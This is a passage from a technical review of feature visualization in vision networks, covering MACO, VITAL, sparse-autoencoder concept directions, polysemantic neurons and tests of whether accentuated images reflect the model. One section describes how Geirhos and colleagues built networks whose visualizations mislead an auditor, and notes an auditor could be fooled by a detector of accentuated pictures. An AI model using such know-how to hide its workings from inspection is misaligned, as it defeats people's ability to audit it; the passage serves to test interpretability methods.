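Hamblin and colleagues also accentuated class scores in AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. They chose λ separately for each model and applied the penalty at the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the way through the network. They kept all other settings from the class-score experiment. The results look similar to those for InceptionV1, but all five networks are convolutional and small by current standards.

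The Fourier method gets worse in deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made pictures from noise for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and averaged their frequency spectra. The pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do, which made them unreadable. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem. Boosting the broad patterns through κ no longer held back the fine detail, and adding more random transformations didn't help.

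#### Fixing the amount of each frequency

MACO, the remedy in that paper, represents each Fourier coefficient as re^(iφ). The magnitude r is the strength of a wave pattern, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every r at its average over natural images and optimises only φ, so the picture can't accumulate excess fine detail. Phase is also what people mainly use to recognise objects.

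Fel and colleagues compared the methods by showing six other classifiers 500 pictures made to raise a vision transformer's class scores. The classifiers assigned between 48% and 84% of the MACO pictures to the intended class, compared with 25% to 62% of the Fourier pictures. A higher class score doesn't always mean a more realistic picture. In a test on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, leaving out the crops and noise more than doubled the score, from 5.05 to 11.7, but moved the pictures further from real photographs of the class.

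For accentuation, r comes from the seed image instead of an average. On InceptionV1, this made the pictures slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier method did. Hamblin and colleagues consider MACO too restrictive for this model, though better suited to deeper ones. Because r fixes the total amount of each pattern over the whole picture, fine detail can move but can't increase. For example, sharpening a cat's whiskers means removing detail elsewhere, perhaps from the grass, and the early-layer penalty discourages that change.

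Serre Lab's *Horama*, a software library for feature visualization, includes MACO, the Fourier method and a version of accentuation. Its default learning rate for the first two is 1.0, which is 20 times the rate used in the accentuation experiments. These defaults suit images that start from noise, but they would probably make a photograph unrecognizable within a few steps.

#### Matching real activations instead of maximising

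MACO does better than the Fourier method on large vision transformers, but it still often fails. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested both methods on two versions of ViT-L that differ in patch size. With 16-pixel patches, the network recognised 44% of the MACO pictures made for its own classes, compared with 25% of the Fourier pictures. With 32-pixel patches, the figures were 25% and 17%.

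VITAL, their alternative, adjusts a picture until its activations have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, such as the crops that activate a neuron most strongly, instead of maximising the score. For each channel, it sorts the activations over all positions and compares them with the sorted activations from the references. If photographs of dogs usually have two or three strong ear responses, a picture covered in ears has too many, and the optimiser removes some. The two transformers recognised 99.8% and 89.6% of the resulting pictures. For targets inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, so that grass that merely appears alongside a bird's beak doesn't end up in the picture of the beak.

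The relevance calculation can start from a direction as well as from a neuron, and Görgün and colleagues apply it to CRAFT directions in VITAL. MACO has also produced pictures of CRAFT directions for every ImageNet class in a ResNet50. Both methods start from noise. VITAL could in principle start from a photograph, but new details could then come from the reference images, and the picture would no longer show only what the direction responds to in that photograph.

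#### Starting from a photograph in a transformer

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, started from photographs and used CLIP models built on vision transformers. They represented the picture as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and optimised all the layers at once. A change that makes sense at several scales receives gradient at each scale, while adversarial noise appears mostly in the finest layer. When they used random shifts, noise and an ensemble of three models without these layers, they got some structure but no coherent picture.

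Starting from a photograph of a road, Fort and Whitaker changed its surface, covered the scene in snow or added a volcano in the background, and the overall layout survived. They used no generative model, which makes their method the closest thing to accentuation on a vision transformer, but the differences are large. The method optimized the similarity between the picture and a written phrase, so it used CLIP's final output rather than a direction in an inner layer. Its objective also has no penalty for moving away from the seed image. The volcano was added to the photograph, so it doesn't show what CLIP had detected in the original. Fort and Whitaker also report that some CLIP models worked very badly, for no obvious reason.

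Researchers have so far mostly visualised concept directions inside transformers by synthesising pictures from noise, as Thasarathan and colleagues did. One of their shared SAE codes responded to brown grass according to its heatmaps, but the pictures synthesised for some of the models also contained birds. Accentuating the code in a photograph of an empty field might show whether it also responds to birds or whether they only appeared alongside the grass.

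#### Editing the activations and decoding them

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, work on real images and on SAE directions in two recent vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They avoid gradient ascent on the picture altogether. For each selected patch, they change the activation vector h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)z_k d_k

where d_k is the concept direction, z_k is its code at that patch, and γ sets the strength. A γ of 1 changes nothing, 2 doubles the concept's contribution and 0 removes it. The edit covers the smallest set of patches that contains 80% of the direction's total activation, with a minimum of four. A separately trained decoder then turns the edited vectors into a picture.

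The method is meant for directions that can't be told apart by their top-activating examples. In one pair, both directions responded to nearly the same places in the same photographs of birds. The edited pictures suggested that one direction represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is.

To test the edited pictures more broadly, Gu and colleagues gave a language model evidence about 1,000 directions and asked which of two new images would activate each direction more, a task where chance is 50%. For DINOv3 on bird photographs, the language model's accuracy was 73.0% with examples of high and low activation, and 74.8% when it also saw the edited pictures. Across four datasets and both transformers, the edited pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight comparisons and lowered it by 0.7 points for DINOv3 on ImageNet. The pictures therefore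 add a little to good examples, mainly where the categories are very similar.

The decoder makes these edits fast and realistic, but a whisker in the result may come from the decoder instead of the direction, which is the problem accentuation was designed to avoid. The decoder also has to work from activation vectors that may not match any real image. A partial check is to feed the decoded picture back into the transformer and measure the direction's code again.

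## Comparing a mixed neuron with its concept directions

No published study appears to have accentuated a polysemantic neuron and its concept directions in the same photographs. Researchers have compared neurons with directions mainly by sorting top-activating examples and by synthesising pictures from noise. Their results suggest that some directions separate the things a neuron mixes. But a photograph often contains only one of the things such a neuron responds to, so accentuating the neuron may give a result as clear as accentuating a direction. A fair test has to allow for this, and the one described below is only a proposal.

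### Grouping the images that excite a neuron

One way to find the directions behind a mixed neuron is to start from its top-activating examples. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* for a late, 2,048-neuron layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1.

They took 130 photographs from each ImageNet class and averaged each photograph's activation vectors over all positions. For each neuron, they selected the 100 photographs with the highest values and grouped them by the distance between their full activation vectors. They removed outliers and any group with fewer than five photographs. They then averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group and scaled the result to length 1 to get a concept direction.

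Neuron 35 responded to apples and sports scenes, and three of its photographs showed mainly a net-like pattern. That group was too small to keep, which left one direction for apples and one for sports. O'Mahony and colleagues synthesised pictures from noise for the neuron and both directions. They could not interpret the neuron's picture, but the apple direction produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the sports direction produced large green areas like playing fields.

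The number of directions depends on the distance threshold, which sets how different two groups must be for the method to keep them separate. For example, neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. With a threshold between about 14 and 17, the method finds one direction for general underwater scenes and another for scuba divers, but above 17 it finds only one direction for both.

Eight people, three of them experts, answered ten questions about concepts from the first eight neurons. They always spotted the image that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The image groups were therefore coherent, but the test had no equivalent questions about the neurons themselves.

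O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images' activation vectors lay much closer to the concept directions than to the neuron's axis. This is weak evidence, because each concept direction is an average of those same vectors and would almost have to be closer to them than one of 2,048 axes.

The average also includes whatever else the photographs have in common. If most of the apple photographs show leaves, the "apple" direction will contain activity caused by leaves, whether or not leaves excite neuron 35. Accentuating the direction could then bring out leaves.

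### Grouping by what drives the neuron

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues address this problem in *PURE* (2024) by grouping images according to how they excited the neuron. For each top image, they compute a number for every neuron i in the previous layer:

R_i = a_i × ∂a_k/∂a_i

Here a_k is the activation of the mixed neuron, a_i is the activation of the earlier neuron i, and R_i estimates how much neuron i contributed to a_k. Suppose the mixed neuron responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. Most of its input might come from fur detectors in a dog photograph and from line detectors in a maze photograph. A boat in the background would change many activations in the layer, but it would hardly affect R if the mixed neuron does not respond to boats.

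K-means then groups the lists of R values. Dreyer and colleagues treat each group as a "virtual neuron" and assign a new image to the group with the nearest centre.

They tested the method on the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, using 100 images per neuron. To judge the groups, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP to compare the crops. Grouping by contributions separated the images better than O'Mahony and colleagues' approach of grouping by activations, for every number of groups from two to five. For example, one ResNet neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images contained aeroplanes and others boats, so the activations made the images look more different than they should.

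The evaluation used CLIP rather than people, and it assessed how photographs were sorted, not synthesised pictures. *PURE* estimates that a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer were clearly mixed, whereas O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the neurons they examined. The networks and criteria differ, but anyone making a comparison shouldn't assume that a randomly chosen neuron is mixed.

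A virtual neuron is the original neuron with a rule for sorting images into groups, so gradient ascent can't target it directly. Later methods turn these groups into units with their own values.

#### Splitting the incoming weights

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They made a copy of the neuron for each concept and removed the copy's incoming connections that mattered mainly for the other concept. A third unit corrects for connections that both copies share, so the network's output stays the same.

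Hesse and colleagues did this for every neuron in the layer that met their definition of mixed. On average, the copies gave 114% and 125% of the original response to images of their own class, and slightly negative responses to the other class. MACO's picture of the original clock and cauliflower neuron contains parts of both objects. The pictures of the copies separate the objects better, though faint cauliflower patterns remain in the clock picture. The method needs class labels to find the two concepts, so it may work less well in earlier layers.

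*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels by clustering the contributions from the previous layer, much as PURE does. It then divides each incoming weight among several subunits so that the subunits' values always add up to the original neuron's value before its activation function. Each subunit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons plus a constant, so it is a direction in that layer that accentuation could target.

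Bağcı and colleagues compared these subunits with neurons and learned dictionaries in the final layer of a DINOv2 model. The table shows some of their results. The coherence score measures how similar the activation vectors of a unit's top 100 images are at the positions where the unit responds most. The win rate is how often a majority of three vision-language models judged a unit's top nine images more coherent than another method's. R² is again the share of variation the method reproduces.

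| Units | Coherence score (%) | Win rate (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 42.8 | 1.00 |
| ReLU SAE | 19.3 | 35.3 | 0.48 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 27.3 | 1.00 |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 47.4 | 0.89 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 55.8 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 57.0 | 0.90 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 78.1 | 0.57 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 66.9 | 1.00 |

Learned directions are therefore not always clearer than neurons. The JumpReLU SAE reproduced almost all of the variation and still did worse than the neurons. The ReLU SAE also did worse, but it reproduced less than half of the variation, so it may have trained badly. The coherence score also has a weakness that Dreyer and colleagues found in activation-based grouping. If a unit detects one detail and the surroundings vary, the activation vectors will be dissimilar even though the unit is easy to interpret.

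### Starting from the directions instead

Gorton worked in the opposite direction, training SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1 and comparing learned features with the neurons most similar to them. Gorton illustrated each feature and neuron with an image synthesised from noise and with photographs from across its range of activation. The range matters because a unit can look coherent in its strongest examples but mixed in weaker ones.

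In the layer conv2d1, one feature responded to a brightness gradient. The neuron most involved in representing it was hard to interpret, and the SAE split that neuron into features for gradients of several orientations, colour contrasts and other patterns. In mixed3b, the SAE split a neuron that detects boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. That neuron was already fairly easy to describe, so the split added more precision than clarity.

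The curve detectors provide evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting an image. Earlier researchers had found a family of neurons in mixed3b that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton showed the network artificial curves with known orientations and radii. Some SAE features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at the missing orientations, so accentuating single neurons could not have revealed these features.

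Another neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the third feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. How fully a neuron splits depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, as with the distance threshold in O'Mahony and colleagues' method.

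Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how often SAE features are clearer. The pictures also started from noise, so nothing in the starting image favored one of a mixed neuron's meanings over another.

### What the photograph already separates

A seed image gives such a hint. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used a close relative of AlexNet to show how much the starting image can matter. They divided the training images for a class into ten clusters and averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre. They then ran gradient ascent from each average, targeting the same neuron each time.

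For the "grocery store" neuron, some results resembled rows of produce and others a shopfront. The method also brought out different facets of neurons inside the network, using the 1,000 validation images that activated each one most. Accentuation penalizes moving away from the starting image, which Nguyen and colleagues' method did not, so the starting image probably influences the result even more.

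A dictionary makes it possible to say when this should matter. If the dictionary rebuilds the layer well, the activation of neuron u is approximately

h_u ≈ b_u + z₁D₁u + z₂D₂u + … + z_mD_mu

where b_u is a constant, z_j is the code for direction j, and D_ju is that direction's entry at neuron u. Suppose only two directions affect the neuron, with an entry of 0.5 for cat faces and 0.4 for car fronts. In a photograph with a cat and no car, the activation is b_u + 0.5z_cat. As long as the car code stays at zero, raising the neuron and raising the cat code are the same task. At the same distance from the seed image, the two accentuated pictures should look nearly identical.

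In a photograph of a cat on the bonnet of a car, the neuron's activation is b_u + 0.5z_cat + 0.4z_car, and gradient ascent can raise either code. If a small change to the picture could raise the cat code by 1 or the car code by 2, sharpening the cat would add 0.5 to the activation and sharpening the car would add 0.8. The car will then probably change more, even though the cat direction has the larger entry. In another photograph, with the car in shadow, the cat might change more. Accentuating the cat code should sharpen the cat in both photographs.

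This argument leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It also assumes that the target is the code rather than the dot product, because the dot product for one direction can include contributions from overlapping directions, as in the two-neuron example. Still, it implies that directions should help in photographs where more than one concept activates the neuron, and that they should bring out the same thing across photographs more consistently than neurons do.

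### A matched comparison

The following procedure would test that prediction:

1. Choose a sample of mixed neurons by a fixed rule, along with some neurons that seem to have a single meaning.
2. Group each neuron's top-activating crops by appearance, using a separate image encoder.
3. Find the concept directions that contribute most to the neuron in each group.
4. Collect seed images that contain one of the neuron's concepts, several or none.
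5. Accentuate the neuron, its concept directions and some control directions in every seed image.
6. Adjust λ for each run so that all the pictures end at the same distance from the seed image in the penalty layer.

InceptionV1's layer mixed4e is a natural place to start, because *Feature Accentuation* gives settings for neurons there. The dictionary should cover the whole layer, since many features in mixed3b seem to be spread over several branches and Gorton's preliminary results for mixed4e are similar.

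#### Choosing the directions

A large entry D_ju makes direction j a candidate, but the direction may rarely be active when the neuron fires. A better measure of its role in a group of images is D_ju multiplied by the average code z_j in that group. A direction with an entry of 0.9 and an average code of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the neuron, while one with an entry of 0.3 and an average code of 4 contributes 1.2.

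The researcher should choose the directions from half of the images and check their contributions on the other half. Otherwise, some directions will look important by chance. If no direction accounts for much of a group, the researcher should report this as a failure of the dictionary. Choosing only neurons that split neatly into concept directions would bias the comparison.

#### Choosing the seed images

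| Content of the seed image | Expected picture for the neuron | Expected picture for the cat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat only | A sharper cat | A sharper cat |
| Car only | A sharper car | Little change, or an invented cat |
| Cat and car | Either or both become sharper | A sharper cat |
| Neither | An invented cat, car or mixture | An invented cat |

Photographs with both concepts are the most informative, but the neurons that most need splitting may have few of them, because superposition works best for features that seldom occur together. Collages could supplement these photographs. The seam in a collage might affect the result, but every target would start from the same collage. For images with both concepts, the score should be averaged over all positions, since a single position could pick out the cat or the car by its location alone.

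Photographs with neither concept show what accentuating each target adds when the concept is absent. If accentuating the cat direction produces as vivid a cat in a picture of an empty beach as in other photographs, a vivid cat is weak evidence of what the network had detected in the original image. The neuron's activation in these photographs should be low but above zero, because a neuron that ReLU has set to zero provides no gradient.

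#### Keeping the amount of change equal

Matching the absolute distance across targets makes the comparison fairer than matching λ or the relative distance D(λ). With the same λ, longer or more responsive directions change the picture more. Matching D(λ) can still allow different amounts of change, because its upper bound depends on the target. If the unpenalised picture ends at a distance of 40 for the neuron and 80 for a direction, and the lower bound is close to zero, then D = 0.5 allows about twice as much change for the direction. Repeating the comparison at several distances would show whether the result depends on the amount of exaggeration.

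The opacity mask can introduce a similar bias. A direction that responds in fewer places than the neuron will have a smaller visible area, so its picture may look cleaner just because the mask hides more of the changes. A first comparison should leave the masks out, and a second can give each target its own mask.

#### Controls and measurements

The comparison also needs randomized directions as a control. These can be made by keeping a concept direction's entry at neuron u and shuffling all its other entries. The shuffled direction has the same length and the same weight on the neuron, so it lacks only the learned combination of other neurons. A completely random direction would be too weak a control because it would have little connection with the neuron. A second control, using dictionary directions that contribute nothing to the neuron, would test whether any direction from the dictionary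 gives equally tidy pictures.

A comparison with the averaged directions of O'Mahony and colleagues would show whether a large dictionary is worth the effort, since those directions can be computed from the neuron's top images alone. DUNE's subunits could represent the circuit-based approach, but they lie in an earlier layer and may require an earlier penalty layer.

The separate encoder from step 2 can measure which concept became stronger by comparing each picture, before and after accentuation, with the groups of top images. Suppose 20 seed images each contain a cat and a car. If the cat gains more than the car in 18 of the cat direction's pictures, while the neuron's pictures split 11 to 9, the direction is more consistent than the neuron. If the shuffled directions also favour one concept 18 times out of 20, that consistency doesn't come from what the dictionary learned.

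If a neuron responds to both the cat and the car in a photograph, a picture that sharpens both represents the neuron accurately. The cat direction's picture leaves out part of that response, so explaining the neuron requires pictures of all the directions that contribute to it in that photograph. These separate pictures may add little if the neuron's own picture clearly shows the cat and the car in different places.

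Starting from neurons also excludes features like the missing curve detectors, which have no neuron of their own. A second sample could start from randomly chosen dictionary directions and pair each with its most similar neuron, as Gorton did. This sample would use the same seed images and distances as the first.

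## Checking that the accentuated image reflects the model

A high target score shows that the optimisation worked, but the network may still process the accentuated image differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated how large this difference can be by building networks whose feature visualizations have nothing to do with their ordinary behaviour.

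### Two routes to the same neuron

One of their constructions adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts, and E is a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. The circuit's output amounts to

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A responds to feathers. For a synthesised image, the second term is zero and A responds to doughnuts. Gradient ascent from noise would therefore produce a doughnut for a unit that ignores doughnuts in every photograph. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

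Accentuation would probably avoid this trap, because the ascent starts from a photograph, so E begins at 1 and the gradient passes through F. But someone who wanted to deceive an auditor could train E to recognise accentuated pictures instead.

Their other construction needs no classifier. It relies on synthesised images usually exciting a neuron far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 layer that output zero for natural images and become active only at these unusually high activations. Synthesising an image for any of the layer's 512 neurons then produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy didn't change. This suggests a quick first check on an accentuated picture, comparing its target score with the highest score of any photograph. If the picture scores higher, the researcher can stop the ascent earlier or raise λ.

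Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Without strong further assumptions about a unit, knowing its highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them doesn't guarantee better predictions of its response to a new image than always guessing the midpoint. The proof doesn't apply directly to accentuation, which stops near a photograph instead of searching for the maximum. Still, one altered photograph shows only one way to raise the score, not how the network responds to other images.

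### Path similarity for class scores

Most networks have not been deliberately manipulated, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the problem in an ordinary InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good synthesised image of a cat should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats in every layer leading to the "cat" score. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a synthesised image and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the result so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 as similar as two photographs of different classes.

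For example, if photographs of the same class correlate at 0.30 and photographs of different classes at 0.20, a synthesised image that correlates at 0.21 scores 0.1. In the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0, which means a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

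*Feature Accentuation* answers this criticism with a similar measurement, using ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Hamblin and colleagues used the pictures from their class-score experiment, in which they had accentuated each of 1,751 photographs towards its own class at five values of λ. In each layer, they correlated every accentuated picture with the other photographs of its class. They excluded the picture's own seed image because including it would have trivially raised the average.

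The accentuated pictures correlated with the photographs more than the photographs did with one another, so Hamblin and colleagues call them "super-natural". An intermediate penalty strength λ worked best. With no penalty, the pictures drifted towards the unnatural paths of ordinary feature visualizations. With a strong penalty, they did very well in early layers but worse in later ones.

#### How a picture can be more typical than a photograph

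The result sounds paradoxical, but a simple model explains how it can happen. Suppose a photograph's activations in some layer are

a = m + e

where m is a pattern common to the whole class and e is whatever is peculiar to that photograph, such as its background. Let m have a variance of 1 across the layer's neurons and e a variance of 3, with no correlation between m and e or between different photographs' e. Two photographs then have a correlation of 1/4 = 0.25.

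If accentuation doubles the common pattern and leaves the rest alone, the activations become 2m + e. Their correlation with another photograph is 2/√(7 × 4) = 0.38, higher than the 0.25 between two photographs. For the same reason, an average face resembles most faces more than those faces resemble each other. A high path similarity therefore means that a picture is typical of its class.

This is weaker than being faithful to the seed image. In the same model, a photograph of an iguana contains none of the "school bus" pattern, so its activations are e and its correlation with photographs of school buses is 0. Adding 2m raises the correlation to 0.38, again higher than the 0.25 between two real school buses. So the misleading picture of an iguana turning into a bus could easily pass the test. Hamblin and colleagues' experiment didn't include such cases, because every photograph already belonged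 to the target class.

The measure can also miss a problem in a few neurons. If a layer has hundreds of thousands of activations and an unnatural pattern in a hundred of them produces most of the rise in the score, the correlation will hardly change. Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so it would not detect an image that makes every activation three times as strong as in any photograph. Some of the similarity is built in, because the accentuation penalty keeps the activations in layer mixed3a close to those of a real photograph, so the layers between the penalty and the target are more informative.

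Geirhos and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, so failing it is evidence against a method, but passing it does not guarantee that the method is reliable. The published accentuation results also cover only class scores in one network, not the neurons or concept directions inside it.

### Repeating the measurement for a direction

A concept direction has no labelled class to supply the comparison photographs, but its own score can supply them. A researcher could proceed as follows:

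1. From photographs not used to learn the dictionary, choose about 50 whose scores along the direction are close to that of the accentuated picture. Exclude the seed image.
2. Choose another 50 photographs in which the direction is inactive.
3. In each layer between the penalty layer and the target layer, compute three average correlations: ρ_ref among the active photographs, ρ_0 between active and inactive photographs, and ρ_x between the accentuated picture and the active photographs.
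4. Compute the rescaled similarity S = (ρ_x − ρ_0) / (ρ_ref − ρ_0).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the unaltered seed image in place of the accentuated picture.

Step 5 matters because the seed image is a photograph and already has some similarity before accentuation. Suppose ρ_0 is 0.20, ρ_ref is 0.40, and accentuation raises the image's correlation from 0.30 to 0.36. S then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The researcher should also accentuate a shuffled version of the direction to the same distance from the seed image. If S again rises to 0.8, the gain comes from the procedure rather than the direction.

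Photographs that activate a direction may have only a small part in common. If the direction detects whiskers, the correlation over the whole image will mostly reflect backgrounds such as sofas and lawns. It is better to crop each photograph around the position of the strongest response and enlarge all the crops in the same way. In a transformer, the relevant content may be somewhere else, so the crop has to cover the patches that caused the response.

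In the target layer, the accentuated picture and the photographs will look alike however the optimiser raised the picture's score, because Step 1 selects photographs with high scores along the direction and gradient ascent gives the picture a high score too. The researcher can remove this automatic agreement by subtracting each activation vector's component along the direction before computing the correlations. If the active photographs fall into several distinct groups, the researcher should compare the picture with each group separately, because the average across groups may not resemble any real image.

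### Randomising the weights

A method that only sharpened edges could produce attractive pictures without reflecting anything the network had learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for this failure in heatmaps. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes.

Hamblin and colleagues applied the test to one photograph of a junco, a small bird, and accentuated it towards each of the four highest-scoring classes, all of them birds. With the trained weights, the picture changed towards each target species. As they randomised more layers, it changed towards seemingly random targets, and eventually it stopped changing.

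The early part of this result shows that the pictures do not come only from the seed image, the Fourier coefficients and the crops. The later part is harder to interpret because Hamblin and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 throughout, and they note that the penalty came to dominate as more layers became random. Choosing λ again for each randomised network would show what the ascent does when the penalty does not dominate.

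This test shows that the accentuated image depends on the model's weights, but not that the image reflects how the model processes a photograph. Adversarial noise would also pass, because it depends closely on the weights, and so would an accentuated image of a meaningless direction.

For a concept direction in the middle of the network, the randomisation has to start at the target layer and work back towards the input. Later layers don't affect the score, so randomising them can't change the picture. The dictionary also describes the trained network's activations. Once randomisation changes those, the direction no longer represents anything in particular, and the picture will almost certainly change. The test is therefore even easier to pass for a learned direction than for a class score.

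### Which other codes change

For a more specific check, the researcher can compute the codes of all the dictionary's directions for both the seed image and the accentuated image, then see which codes changed besides the target's.

Some side effects are legitimate. If the target is a direction for cat faces, a code for whiskers should rise with it. The photographs in the dataset show how much of this to expect. Let b_k be the average rise in code k for each unit of rise in the target code j, estimated by regression over many photographs. The unexpected change in code k is

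Δz_k − b_k Δz_j

where Δ is the difference between the accentuated picture and the seed image. Suppose the cat-face code rises by 5. If b is 0.4 for whiskers, a rise of 2 in the whisker code is exactly what photographs would predict. If b is 0 for car fronts and their code rises by 3, the picture shows more than the target concept. A large unexpected fall is a warning too, because the ascent may be raising the score by suppressing a competing concept.

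Codes are comparable only after multiplying each by the length of its direction. With a TopK SAE, a code can drop to zero just because another code displaced it from the k largest, so it helps to look at the values before the TopK step as well.

The codes don't capture activity that the dictionary can't represent, so the researcher should also compare the reconstruction error before and after accentuation. If the dictionary leaves 10% of the variation unexplained for the seed image and 40% for the accentuated image, much of the new activity lies outside the patterns that the dictionary learned from photographs.

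### Which part of the picture raises the score

Faint changes in one part of the image may account for most of the rise in the score, but a viewer who notices sharper whiskers elsewhere will assume that the whiskers caused it. In transformers, looking at where the direction is active won't reveal which changes raised the score, as the example of the "despair" direction on the patch of floor showed.

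Han and colleagues tested this problem on photographs, using SAEs trained on each layer of the CLIP model ViT-L/14. They traced the code back through the encoder and the transformer to find which input patches had contributed to it, rather than ranking patches by how active the direction was in them. They compared four ways of doing this, and AttnLRP worked best. It passes a contribution score backwards layer by layer, with special rules for the attention steps, where patches exchange information.

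To compare the rankings, they inserted patches from the photograph into a blank image in order of ranked importance and measured how quickly the code recovered. Across the layers tested, it recovered much faster with the traced patches than with the most active ones. The traced patches had a modest advantage even for directions whose activity was in the expected place. In one case, a direction seemed to represent open mouths based on its most active patches, but tracing showed that it also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

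A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so the recovered code may partly reflect the network's response to the blank area. The ranking comparison is still useful because this problem affects both methods.

The same idea works well for accentuation, with the seed image in place of the blank one. The researcher pastes patches from the accentuated picture into it, starting with those that look most changed to a viewer. Suppose the full accentuation raises the target score from 2 to 8. If pasting in the whiskers alone raises it to 7, the visible change accounts for most of the effect. If the score rises only to 3, most of the effect came from something the viewer probably overlooked, or from a combination of changes. Pasting can create edges at the patch borders, so a useful control is to paste in patches of the same size from a picture made with a shuffled direction.

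### Removing the direction from the activations

A direction can respond reliably to a concept and still have no influence on what the network does next. To test its influence, a researcher can edit the activations and run the rest of the network. Stevens and colleagues used the following procedure with their vision SAEs:

1. Encode the activation vector h and reconstruct it as ĥ.
2. Record the error, h − ĥ.
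3. Change the code of the chosen direction, for example to zero.
4. Reconstruct the vector from the edited codes.
5. Add the recorded error back.
6. Compare the output with the original one.

Step 5 makes setting code z_j to zero equivalent to subtracting z_j d_j from h. Without this step, the output would also change because of whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The subtraction is less destructive than removing everything in h that points along d_j. If the cat and car directions overlap, removing everything along "cat" would also remove part of "car".

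Stevens and colleagues first tried this on bird species, with an SAE on the second-to-last layer of a 12-layer CLIP model and a simple classifier that identified 79.9% of the birds correctly. When they suppressed a direction for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to grey kingbird, which lacks the yellow, and suppressing a dark necklace pattern changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

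They also used DINOv2 with a classifier that labels each part of a scene. When they suppressed a "sand" direction in every patch of a beach photograph, the sand's label changed to "earth" or "water" while the other labels hardly changed. Suppressing a direction for cars also removed a van, so "vehicle" might be a better name for that direction. These examples are persuasive because the researchers could state in advance what should happen. However, Stevens and colleagues found these individual cases by exploring, and they give no success rate over a random sample of directions. The scene classifier was also fairly weak, with an average overlap of 35.1% between predicted and true regions.

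#### Removing the effect of an accentuation

These edits show that a direction affects the output for photographs. To connect this with an accentuated picture, the researcher needs to combine the two. Let Y(x) be a class score for the seed image and Y(x′) the score for the accentuated picture. Let Y₋ be the same score after subtracting the direction's contribution from the activations. The share of the effect that depends on the direction is

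share = 1 − (Y₋(x′) − Y₋(x)) / (Y(x′) − Y(x))

Suppose accentuating a "cat face" direction raises the "tabby cat" score from 8 to 12. If the score goes from 7 to 8 with the direction removed, the rise shrinks from 4 to 1, so the share of the rise that depends on the direction is 0.75. If it goes from 7 to 11, the rise is still 4 and the share is 0, which means the score rose for reasons unrelated to the chosen direction. Subtracting an unrelated direction with an equally large contribution would show how much any edit of that size disturbs the score.

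#### Editing the weights

Flovik tested directions on a larger scale by permanently changing a classifier's weights. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. To suppress a direction, *SALVE* multiplies each weight from neuron j to the classifier's output by

max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

where c_j is the direction's entry for that neuron and α sets the strength. Suppressing the main "church" direction reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero in both networks, with little effect on the other nine classes.

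This edit isolates a direction less cleanly than subtracting its code would. If c_j is 0.5 and α is 2, the neuron loses all its influence on every class, including its influence through other directions. The edit probably caused little damage on Imagenette because the ten classes are so different. On CIFAR-100, strong suppression changed the accuracy of other classes more than on Imagenette, and one direction responded to babies, boys and girls.

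Disabling a class is also a fairly easy test to pass. Flovik got similar results without any learned direction, by adding a correction to the weights based on a single photograph of the class. The near-zero accuracy therefore shows that the "church" direction influences the classification, but it is little evidence that the direction represents a single visual concept.

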